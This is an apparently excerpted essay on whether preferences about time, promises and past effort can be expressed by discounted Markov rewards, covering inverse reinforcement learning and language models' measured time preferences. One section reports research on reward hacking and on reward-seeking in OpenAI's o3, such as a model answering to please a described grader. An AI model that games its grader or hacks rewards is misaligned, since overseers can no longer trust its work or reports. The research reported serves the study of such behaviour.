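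The second life also fulfils the person's early wish to make the first marriage work, which might explain the difference. To test this, Velleman supposes that the person always had an equally strong wish to start again with someone else, but never acted on it. Each life then fulfils one wish and frustrates the other, and Velleman still prefers the life in which the effort paid off.

The marriages do not yet count against Temporal γ-indifference, because a reward need not measure momentary well-being. A designer could attach a penalty to divorce. Another of Velleman's examples is harder for the axiom. In it, a politician's years of toil end in either an election victory or a lottery win. Suppose the toil is worth −4, the victory and the lottery win are each worth 10 on their own, and the victory is worth 3 more after the toil because it makes the toil worthwhile.

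| History | Utility |
|---|---|
| victory | 10 |
| lottery win | 10 |
| toil, victory | 9 |
| toil, lottery win | 6 |

Under the axiom, toil multiplies the gap between the two endings by a fixed factor. The gap is 0 without the toil and 3 after it, so the axiom fails, because 0 multiplied by any factor is still 0. Memorylessness also fails, because the toil turns indifference between the endings into a preference.

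*When the Shape of a Life Matters* offers a different reply. It argues that, of two kinds of shape, one can be good for people at particular moments and the other cannot be good for them at all. If this is right, the value of a life may still be a sum of momentary goods, with the politician's victory a moment worth 13. But the victory is worth 13 only because of the toil before it, so this reply does not defend memorylessness.

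A critic may also deny that the rising life, or the rewarded effort, is better. Velleman does not insist on these particular judgements, only that they are reasonable ones to entertain. That is enough here. If a reasonable person may hold such a preference, rationality does not forbid it. (The experiments on sequences show that many people do hold preferences of this kind, but not that they are right to.)

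### Promises and turns

Some goods depend on the past in a more ordinary way. Suppose the courier has one parcel left, and delivering it to Bob is worth 10 while delivering it to Ann is worth 9. If the courier has promised it to Ann, giving it to Bob breaks the promise and is worth 5. The promise changes the advantage of choosing Bob from 1 to −4, which would require a discount factor of −4. Neither the axiom nor memorylessness allows a negative factor.

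Taking turns has the same formal structure as the task of making one left turn and one right turn, but its goal is hard to dismiss as a whim. If two villages share a service that can reach only one of them each day, the fair choice today is the village that missed out yesterday.

A defender of memorylessness can reply that these goods lie in the future. People lose trust in someone who breaks promises, and a neglected village complains. An agent that cares about trust and complaints can then treat the past as evidence about what will happen, without valuing it for its own sake. This reply probably covers most everyday cases, but not a promise that nobody else knows about, made to someone who has since died. A person who keeps that promise gains nothing later. It is hard to find a contradiction in keeping it, though some would call the act pointless.

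### Should bygones count?

Someone who has paid for a concert and then falls ill should not go merely because of the money. The general advice to let bygones be bygones means only that one should compare the options that are still open. This is not the same as memorylessness, though it sounds similar.

An agent that ranks whole histories already follows the advice not to throw good money after bad, because every history it can still bring about begins with the same past. In the concert case, the ticket price lowers the value of both options equally, so it cancels. The promise to Ann is also part of both histories, but it does not cancel, because it makes one option a betrayal. Memorylessness requires every past to cancel as the ticket price does, and the argument for the advice does not support that requirement.

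In *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, Pitis uses the term *Markov preference* for the assumption that preferences do not depend on the time or the past, and lists four ways to justify it. A theorist can consider the agent only at its first step, when it has no past. The standard ways of scoring policies already imply the assumption. Typical learning agents cannot violate it, because of how engineers build them. A designer can also make it true by adding enough of the past to the agent's states. These are good reasons to use the assumption in a theory or a design, but none of them shows that caring about the past is irrational, and the last one accommodates an agent that cares about the past.

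Pitis also defends strong assumptions about preferences in general, arguing that without them an observer could infer little about future behaviour from past behaviour, and learning would be impossible. This explains why researchers want preferences to have a simple structure, but being hard to predict does not make an agent irrational. Moreover, an agent that keeps its promises can be easier to predict than one that does not.

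### Consistent plans without memorylessness

The argument from consistency seems stronger. An agent that makes plans and then abandons them can end up with the outcome it ranked last, as happened to the agent that kept putting off work to play. If memoryless agents were the only ones that could keep to their plans, every rational agent would have reason to be memoryless.

But they are not the only ones. Suppose a coin toss decides whether today's parcel goes to the north or south village, and the courier chooses where tomorrow's goes. A history is worth 10 if each village gets one parcel and 4 if one village gets both.

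| Plan for tomorrow | If north got today's | If south got today's | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serve the other village | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Serve north | 4 | 10 | 7 |
| Serve south | 10 | 4 | 7 |
| Serve the same village | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Before the toss, the courier's best plan is to serve whichever village did not get the parcel the day before. If north gets the parcel, the courier compares "north, south", worth 10, with "north, north", worth 4, and follows the plan by serving south. It also follows the plan if south gets the parcel. But its ranking of the two villages depends entirely on what happened the day before, so it violates memorylessness.

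The argument works for any utility function over finite histories. Let h stand for what may have happened by some later time, and P(h) for its probability. The expected utility of a plan is

Σ P(h) × (expected utility of the whole history, given h)

Suppose that a plan is best at the start, but that after some possible history h the agent would do better to depart from it. Replacing the plan's instructions for h with the better ones would raise one term in the sum that gives the plan's expected utility and leave the others unchanged. The revised plan would then have been better from the start, which contradicts the assumption. So the agent never has reason to depart from its best plan, provided it keeps the same utility function, updates its probabilities on what has happened, and remembers enough of h to tell which instructions apply. The argument does not require the value of the future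 to be independent of the past.

Pitis derives the memoryless formula from a version of dynamic consistency in which the agent compares its plans again in the states that follow an action. The description of those states leaves out the action, so the axiom requires the agent to forget what it has just done as well as stick to its ranking. Only the forgetting rules out the courier that alternates between villages. In the later work on combining objectives, Pitis observes that the Markov assumption enters through the definition of what the agent compares, although the proofs never cite it. If each prospect includes its own history, the agent can satisfy dynamic consistency with weights that depend on the past.

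The debate about discounting contains a similar unstated assumption. Callender cites a result by the economist Yoram Halevy that any two of stationarity, time consistency and *time invariance* imply the third. Time invariance means that preferences stay the same when the present and all the rewards move by the same amount. So consistency implies stationarity only for an agent that doesn't care about the calendar date. Strotz gives the example of a person who does care, because they want champagne on their birthday and value it much less the day after. This person can plan consistently, and Callender says that everyone accepts the preference. The customer who wants a parcel at exactly the third step may have just as good a reason.

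### Risks that never materialised

The alternating courier cares about what has happened. An agent might also care, more controversially, about what could have happened but did not. The economist Peter Hammond showed that, under some technical conditions, an agent with consistent plans must maximise expected utility if its choices depend only on what can still occur, an assumption called *consequentialism*. Machina (1989), in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*, rejects consequentialism to defend agents that violate independence. Gul and Lantto (1990), in *Betweenness Satisfying Preferences and Dynamic Choice*, quote Machina's view that a risk the agent has borne is gone "in the sense of having been consumed", which does not make it irrelevant.

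Bradley and Stefánsson, in *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency*, discuss a case in which past risk seems to matter. Someone has a single good to give to either Robbie or Bobbie and does not mind who gets it, but prefers to toss a coin because that gives both a chance. This preference violates independence, under which a mixture of two equally good options is exactly as good as either. It also seems to give the person a reason to toss again if the coin favours Bobbie, since they preferred a toss to simply giving Bobbie the good. Bradley and Stefánsson answer that a second toss would raise Robbie's overall chance to three quarters and cut Bobbie's to one quarter. An agent that counts the chance Robbie has already had will therefore give the good to Bobbie, as planned.

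The alternating courier does not need this defence, because it treats a village that nearly got a parcel like any other village without one. The courier satisfies independence, and it also satisfies consequentialism if we take whole histories as the outcomes. So one can reject everything Machina wrote about past risk and still let past events count.

The replies to Machina therefore do not affect the courier's case. Gul and Lantto propose a weaker form of consequentialism, under which an option that was best at the start must still be best if the agent later faces a choice that includes it and no new options. They prove that this is equivalent to *betweenness* for an agent whose preferences are consistent, continuous and always favour better odds. Betweenness is the condition that an agent indifferent between two lotteries is also indifferent between either one and any mixture of them. The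 person who prefers to toss a coin violates betweenness, but Gul and Lantto suggest that such cases are about fairness and matter less to a theory of rational choice under uncertainty.

Border and Segal (1994), in *Dynamic Consistency Implies Approximately Expected Utility Preferences*, show that even agents that are consistent in Machina's sense come arbitrarily close to expected utility once a sufficiently unlikely event has occurred, if their preferences are smooth. This reduces how much past risks can matter, but it does not support memorylessness, because expected utility is compatible with every utility function over histories. *Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* (2018), by contrast, argues that if an agent's attitudes to uncertain prospects are among its ends, arguments from consistency cannot show that those attitudes are irrational.

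### Writing the past into the event

A defender of separability can also reply by describing events more fully, as the philosopher John Broome does to defend expected utility. On this approach, any feature that gives a reason to prefer an outcome belongs in the description of that outcome. Bradley and Stefánsson note that the coin toss can be treated this way. Once the outcomes include the chances that Robbie and Bobbie had, the preference for tossing no longer violates separability, at least formally.

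The politician's case works in the same way. If "victory after toil" and "victory without toil" are different events, the first can have a reward of 13 and the second a reward of 10. Toil then has a reward of −4 and a factor of 1, and the totals are correct. "Break a promise" and "serve the village that missed out" can also have their own rewards. This is the same repair as adding history to the state.

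However, as with the clock, the agent must now also rank impossible histories, such as one where "victory after toil" occurs with no toil before it. Pitis objects to a similar demand elsewhere in the theory of discounting, arguing that it makes no sense for a chess agent to evaluate a game in which the same opening move occurs again and again.

The reply also weakens the claim it is meant to defend, because the axiom does not separate rational goals about time from irrational ones under either kind of description. If the descriptions are brief, the axiom excludes keeping a promise for its own sake, taking turns and making past effort worthwhile, all of which a rational agent can have as goals. If the descriptions include the whole past, it excludes nothing that the other four axioms allow.

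Broome avoids this emptiness by letting us describe two outcomes as different only if it is rational to prefer one to the other. A broken promise would then count as a real difference, while a bare liking for the number three might not. But to apply this rule, we must already know which preferences about time are rational, and people disagree about that. Parfit described a man who cares about his pain in the ordinary way, except that he would rather have it on a Tuesday. Anyone who finds this preference irrational can object to it without mentioning separability. Followers of David Hume, who criticise preferences only when they conflict with one another, have no objection to it.

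## What does the constraint mean for AI systems trained with rewards?

The Markov Reward Theorem describes which preferences a reward function can represent, not which preferences training produces. An agent's preferences can match a reward function even if the agent has never received a reward, and a system trained on a reward function can end up with preferences that don't match it. The theorem therefore doesn't imply that a courier trained with γ = 1 will be indifferent to delay.

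Suppose every training shift is short and has more parcels than the courier can deliver. Hurrying then always earns more reward, and training may leave the courier with a preference for speed itself. During those shifts, it would behave exactly like a courier that cares only about delivering parcels. But given a single parcel and a whole day, it would still prefer to deliver at once, which violates strict time-indifference. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) cites a similar real case, in which an agent rewarded for collecting a coin learned to run to the right because the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level.

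### Do trained systems come to want reward?

Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues that AI systems trained with rewards do not, in general, learn to maximise reward. On this view, a reward strengthens whatever computations led to it. Suppose a person presses a button to reward a robot each time it puts rubbish in a bin. The robot's network is processing rubbish and bins when the reward arrives, so training strengthens its tendency to recognise rubbish and carry it to a bin. Training gives it no tendency to seek the button, because the network is not processing the button at those moments. Even if the robot later learns what the button does, it has no reason to press it. Turner calls an agent a reward optimiser only if it reliably chooses reward without the task over the task without reward.

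One reply is that training selects for agents that get a lot of reward. Turner answers that it selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward, such as getting rubbish into bins. Evolution selected for genetic fitness but did not produce creatures that aim at it. Some theorems guarantee that a learning method eventually finds the best policy for its reward, but Turner thinks their conditions never hold in the real world, where an agent that tried every action at least once would soon destroy itself.

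Turner limits the argument to model-free policy-gradient methods, which adjust behaviour directly instead of first learning how the environment works, and had not analysed what changes when the network starts out as a language model. *When is reward ever the optimization target*, an online discussion of the essay, reports that the writer gwern disagrees and thinks reward is the target for a broad range of algorithms. A comment in the discussion explains how a model-free method could train a network that plans for reward. If the rewarded option changes from time to time, the network may learn to switch after five failures, because five failures make it likely that the option has changed. The trained network then maximises reward using a model of its environment, although the training method has no such model.

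Many AI systems exploit flaws in how they are scored, which is known as reward hacking. In a later reply, *2025-era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target*, Turner argues that this is specification gaming, in which a system does what the scoring literally favours instead of what the designer meant. A system can do that without having reward as its goal. Turner adds that, apart from work on tampering with the reward mechanism, there were no experiments on whether models choose actions because those actions maximise reward.

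Højmark and colleagues, from OpenAI and Apollo Research, have since run experiments close to this. Their full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends causally on its beliefs about what the grader prefers. To change those beliefs, the researchers trained two copies of a model on invented documents. In the first copy's documents, the grader rewards one style of code and another authority, such as the user or OpenAI's leadership, wants the opposite style. In the second copy's documents, these preferences are swapped. If the first copy uses the style its grader rewards 90% of the time, and the second copy uses that same style 30% of the time, the gap in the grader's favour is 60 percentage points.

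Højmark and colleagues applied the method to successive versions of OpenAI's o3 model from a capabilities-focused training run with no safety training. The grader's gap tended to grow during training, while the gaps between other authorities stayed comparatively flat and near zero. The late version's honesty also depended much more on what it believed the grader rewarded. As a check, they measured a model that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to reward-hack. Its gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model.

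These results weaken the case for expecting language models not to seek reward. A language model has read about graders before its reward training starts, so it may already have thoughts about reward that training could strengthen, and Turner accepts that a reward optimiser could develop this way. In one test, a late version was asked for a random odd number, but a stray block of data described a grader that rewarded even ones, and the model answered 4. However, the measure does not distinguish a model that wants approval for its own sake from one that uses approval to protect some other goal, so Turner could still be right that these models do not ultimately value reward.

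Even if a model seeks reward, that does not settle its attitude to time. In Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers*, the classic reward-seeker wants a high reward on the current episode. Such an agent satisfies Temporal γ-indifference if the transition that ends the episode has a discount factor of 0. It could still discount or not within the episode. The experiments with o3 varied what the grader rewarded but not when it gave the reward, so they provide no evidence about o3's attitude to time.

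### Writing a reward by hand

A designer who writes a Markov reward accepts the time condition, whatever preferences the trained system ends up with, because training uses that reward to evaluate the system. Because the condition limits which goals such a reward can express, Abel and colleagues recommend staying open to other ways of describing goals, such as constraints and logical formulas.

Abel and Ho explain how a designer can accept the time condition without noticing. They compare rewards to the form of a sentence and the preferences behind them to its meaning. A list of rewards expresses no definite preferences until the designer also chooses a rule for combining them, and that rule introduces the time condition. If a designer lowers the discount factor γ only to make learning easier, the goal changes even though every reward stays the same.

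One way to catch such a mistake is to compare the ranking that the reward and discount produce with the ranking the customer wants. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues, 2025) proposes a score for this, which is 1 when the rankings agree completely and −1 when one reverses the other. It counts the pairs of histories or lotteries on which the rankings agree, subtracts those on which they disagree, and adjusts for ties. In a promising but very small study of 11 practitioners, access to the score raised by 41% the rate at which they picked a reward that trained a good policy.

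Suppose the customer who wants a parcel at exactly the third step ranks delivery after two waits above delivery after zero, one or three, and is indifferent between those three. A courier with γ = 0.9 prefers earlier deliveries to later ones, so it agrees with only one of the customer's three strict preferences and scores −0.24. Without a clock or a memory, no Markov reward can score above 0.33 on these four histories. If every candidate reward scores badly, a designer has reason to suspect that the problem lies in what the agent observes as well as in the reward values.

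Two recent critiques of scalar reward do not dispute the time condition. Abel and colleagues doubt completeness and also question independence, citing the Allais paradox, a pair of choices between gambles in which many people violate independence. Hamidi and Deacon, in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, dispute the same two axioms on biological grounds. They argue that completeness fails because evolution produces organisms for different niches, such as grass and grasshoppers, and there is no fact about which is better. An animal that must gather food while keeping its risk of death under a limit may do best to forage on a random half of occasions. Maximising a scalar reward never requires randomising, so the animal's goal violates independence.

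Hamidi and Deacon list Temporal γ-indifference among the five axioms without objecting to it, possibly because violations of it are easier to repair than violations of independence. They accept that a richer state can handle drives whose importance depends on context. A richer state can also make a goal about time satisfy Temporal γ-indifference, just as an animal's hunger lets the value of food depend on when the animal last ate. No addition to the state restores independence. But the repair works only if the state records the right facts, so the lack of objections is weak evidence that the axiom is harmless in practice.

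### Inferring a reward from behaviour

In *inverse reinforcement learning*, a designer watches a person act and works out which rewards would explain the behaviour, instead of writing a reward directly. Most versions assume that the person discounts at a constant rate. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) studies the case where the person does not.

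Their example is a person deciding whether to join a gym. Joining has a reward of −1, exercising −16, enjoying the benefits 30, and going home 0. Suppose the person discounts hyperbolically, so that rewards one and two steps away have weights of ½ and ⅓. At the start, joining and then exercising is worth −1 − 8 + 10 = 1, which is better than going home. Once the person has joined, exercising is worth −16 + 15 = −1, so going home is better.

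The person's behaviour depends on how they deal with this change. Skalse and Abate call the person *resolute* if they keep to the original plan and exercise, *naïve* if they join and then go home, and *sophisticated* if they foresee the change and never join. All three would act alike with constant discounting.

Suppose an observer sees the naïve person join and go home, and assumes constant discounting. The observer has to conclude that joining is no worse than doing nothing, and that the benefits of exercise aren't worth the effort. A machine acting on these conclusions might renew the membership every year and never book a session. With the true rewards and γ = 0.9, joining and exercising is worth 8.9, so a machine using those values would have encouraged the person to exercise.

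Knowing how the person discounts would prevent this mistake, but Skalse and Abate prove that it does not always tell the machine what to do. For example, suppose a hyperbolic discounter is outside a café, where staying outside is worth 1.2. The observer is considering two hypotheses about the other rewards:

| | Going in | Coffee, one step later | Tea, one step later | Going in for coffee, next step weighted ½ | Going in for coffee, next step weighted 0.9 |
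|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1.8 |
| Hypothesis 2 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 1 | 1 |

The person behaves the same way under both hypotheses. They stay outside because 1 is less than 1.2, and if they went in, they would prefer coffee to tea by the same amount. No number of observations in this setting can distinguish the hypotheses. Yet a machine with γ = 0.9 should go in under the first and stay outside under the second.

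Skalse and Abate consider people who choose somewhat randomly but favour better actions, in tasks that must end within a fixed number of steps. They show that this problem arises whenever the person and the machine give different weights to the next step and the person can influence which states they reach. Even when those weights match, differences in later weights cause the same ambiguity in some longer tasks. They leave the effects of assuming the wrong discount, as the gym's observer did, to further work.

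The ambiguity matters when the machine has to act on the person's goals with a different discount, as happens when engineers put a learned reward into a standard agent with a constant γ. It does no harm if the machine only has to imitate the person in the same setting.

### Learning a reward from comparisons

Designers can also show people pairs of short clips of an agent's behaviour and ask which clip they prefer. To turn the answers into rewards, the designers need a formula for how a person scores a clip. The most popular formula adds up the rewards in the clip. In *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, Marklund and Van Roy (2024) object that people also think about what will happen after the clip ends.

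In their example, a robot should reach some treasure quickly, and each step gives a reward of −1. One clip shows a single step to the left, and another shows a longer move with a total reward of −2. The sum of rewards favours the first clip. But someone will prefer the second if they think the left side is a dead end, and the first if they think the robot can leave on the left and reappear on the right, near the treasure.

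A second formula scores each step by how much worse it is than the best step available. This takes the future into account but assumes that the person understands the environment. If the person wrongly thinks the robot will reappear on the right, a machine that knows better has to explain the preference by inventing a large reward on the left. Marklund and Van Roy recommend a third formula, which adds the person's own estimate of the future to the rewards in the clip:

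score = r(step 1) + r(step 2) + … + V(final state)

The mistaken belief then affects only V, and the rewards stay correct. Under two assumptions, the Alignment Theorem guarantees that such a formula fits the person's choices between clips, and that any rewards that fit in this way also rank endless futures as the person does.

The theorem does not justify the time condition, because it assumes that some reward function already expresses the person's preferences over endless futures. Futures are compared by their discounted totals as γ approaches 1, so they are ranked first by long-run average reward and then, if the averages are equal, by finite differences in total reward. The theorem also assumes that the person prefers one clip to another exactly when they prefer the future they imagine following it.

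All three formulas fail to capture some preferences about order. Suppose each of the courier's jobs starts and ends at the depot. One clip shows a parcel delivery and then a recharge, and another shows them in the reverse order. The clips contain the same steps and end in the same state, so they get equal scores whatever the rewards and the estimate V are. The model therefore predicts an even split between the clips, and if a customer always prefers the second, the model can only account for this as chance.

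### Scoring a whole answer

The constraint is much weaker for a language model whose training scores each answer as a whole. The model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. If we treat each token as an action and the text so far as the observation, every transition includes the whole conversation so far. A score for the finished answer is then a Markov reward for the last token, even if the score depends on everything before that token. A grader can therefore reward an answer for putting its conclusion first, never repeating an example, or having a joke in the third sentence.

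The designer keeps this freedom whatever the discount. With γ = 1, the score counts in full however long the answer is. With γ = 0.99 per token, a score at the end of a 1,000-token answer has a weight of only about 0.00004, which gives a reward-maximising model a strong reason to be brief. But the grader has the answer's length, so the designer could multiply that score by about 23,000 to cancel the discount, which means that a discount changes the goal in a finite answer only if the designer doesn't correct for it.

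The score often comes from a model of people's judgements. Lambert notes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that these reward models treat a person's judgements as independent, although preferences can shift as someone labels many answers in a row. The model can therefore capture a preference about the order of sentences within an answer but miss the effect of the order in which the person read the answers.

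Some facts about timing are also missing from the text. A transcript records the order of the tokens but not how many minutes passed, unless something prints the time. A score given when the answer ends can't depend on what the user later does with the answer.

Long tasks bring back part of the original constraint. If a task involves more text than a model can take in at once, the agent has to drop or summarise earlier text. Suppose a language model schedules the courier's deliveries and promises a parcel to Ann early in the day, but the promise later drops out of its text. A grader with the full log can still penalise giving the parcel to Bob, so the designer can still express the goal. But the model now sees the same text whether or not it made the promise, so it must act the same way in both cases. A summary solves this only if it includes the promise.

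### Time preferences measured in language models

Several studies have measured how language models choose between money now and money later. In *LLM economicus* (Ross, Kim and Lo, 2024), every model tested discounted later money more steeply than people do, for sums of up to $1,000 and delays from one month to 50 years. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) reports that the choices of OpenAI's GPT-4o closely fit a hyperbolic discount curve and poorly fit a constant discount rate. The hyperbolic fit was better for larger models, although the main analysis excluded models whose answers gave no consistent curve.

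The February 2026 version of *EconEvals* (Fish, Shephard and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 models by having each choose for a user between $100 now and a larger sum in one month, six months, one year or five years. The researchers asked each question 20 times, reversing the order of the options half the time, and found the annual interest rate that best matched each model's answers. The rates ranged from 3.8% for GPT-5 mini to 11.4% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A reliability score, which is 1 when a single rate explains every choice, ranged from 0.75 to 0.98 and tended to be higher for newer models. Giving the user one of 36 names made no significant difference.

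In every question the delay applies to the user's money, so these rates are not the models' discount factors for reward. A model that seeks a good score gets it at the end of its answer whichever option it picks, so a model with γ = 1 could recommend taking the money now. The rates may not reflect a preference for early money either, because a user who can save and borrow should compare the offers using market interest rates. GPT-4o's hyperbolic curve also doesn't show that it violates Temporal γ-indifference, because the dates are part of the text and a Markov reward over that text could produce any curve. A direct test would give a model control over when its own rewards arrived and vary only the delay.

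Other studies found less stable answers. Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues (2025) report in *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* that two reasoning models, DeepSeek-Reasoner and grok-3-mini, chose later options when prompts encouraged them to think about the future. In *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), models chose between a smaller sum soon and a larger one later. A consistent discounter should become more willing to wait as the extra payment rises or the delay shrinks, but most of the models, including several that reason before they answer, did not.

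Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, gave models a standard 27-question test designed for people. They found hyperbolic discount rates between an eighth and a third of the human rate of about 0.013 per day. At these rates, money loses half its value after about 77 days for people and more than 200 days for the models. At the 4.9% a year that Fish and colleagues measured for GPT-5, the same loss takes about 14 years. The studies used different models and questions, so neither figure is a general measure of how patient language models are. Asking for step-by-step reasoning made a 4-billion-parameter model more biased towards the present and an 8-billion-parameter model more patient.

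Rios-Sialer and colleagues also tested whether models could respect a deadline. They offered $20,000 in six months or $100,000 to $500,000 in ten years, and set a deadline of one to five years, so only the smaller sum could arrive in time. The 4-billion-parameter model chose the larger sum about half the time. Its choice depended on the order of the options, but the size of the payment made almost no difference. Of the 30 models tested, only leading commercial ones, including the Claude models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4, chose correctly at least 95% of the time. The smaller Claude models did so with a simple rule that failed at longer horizons. For the weaker models, a choice that ignores a date may be a failure to reason about the date, and is weak evidence about whether the model has a preference about time.
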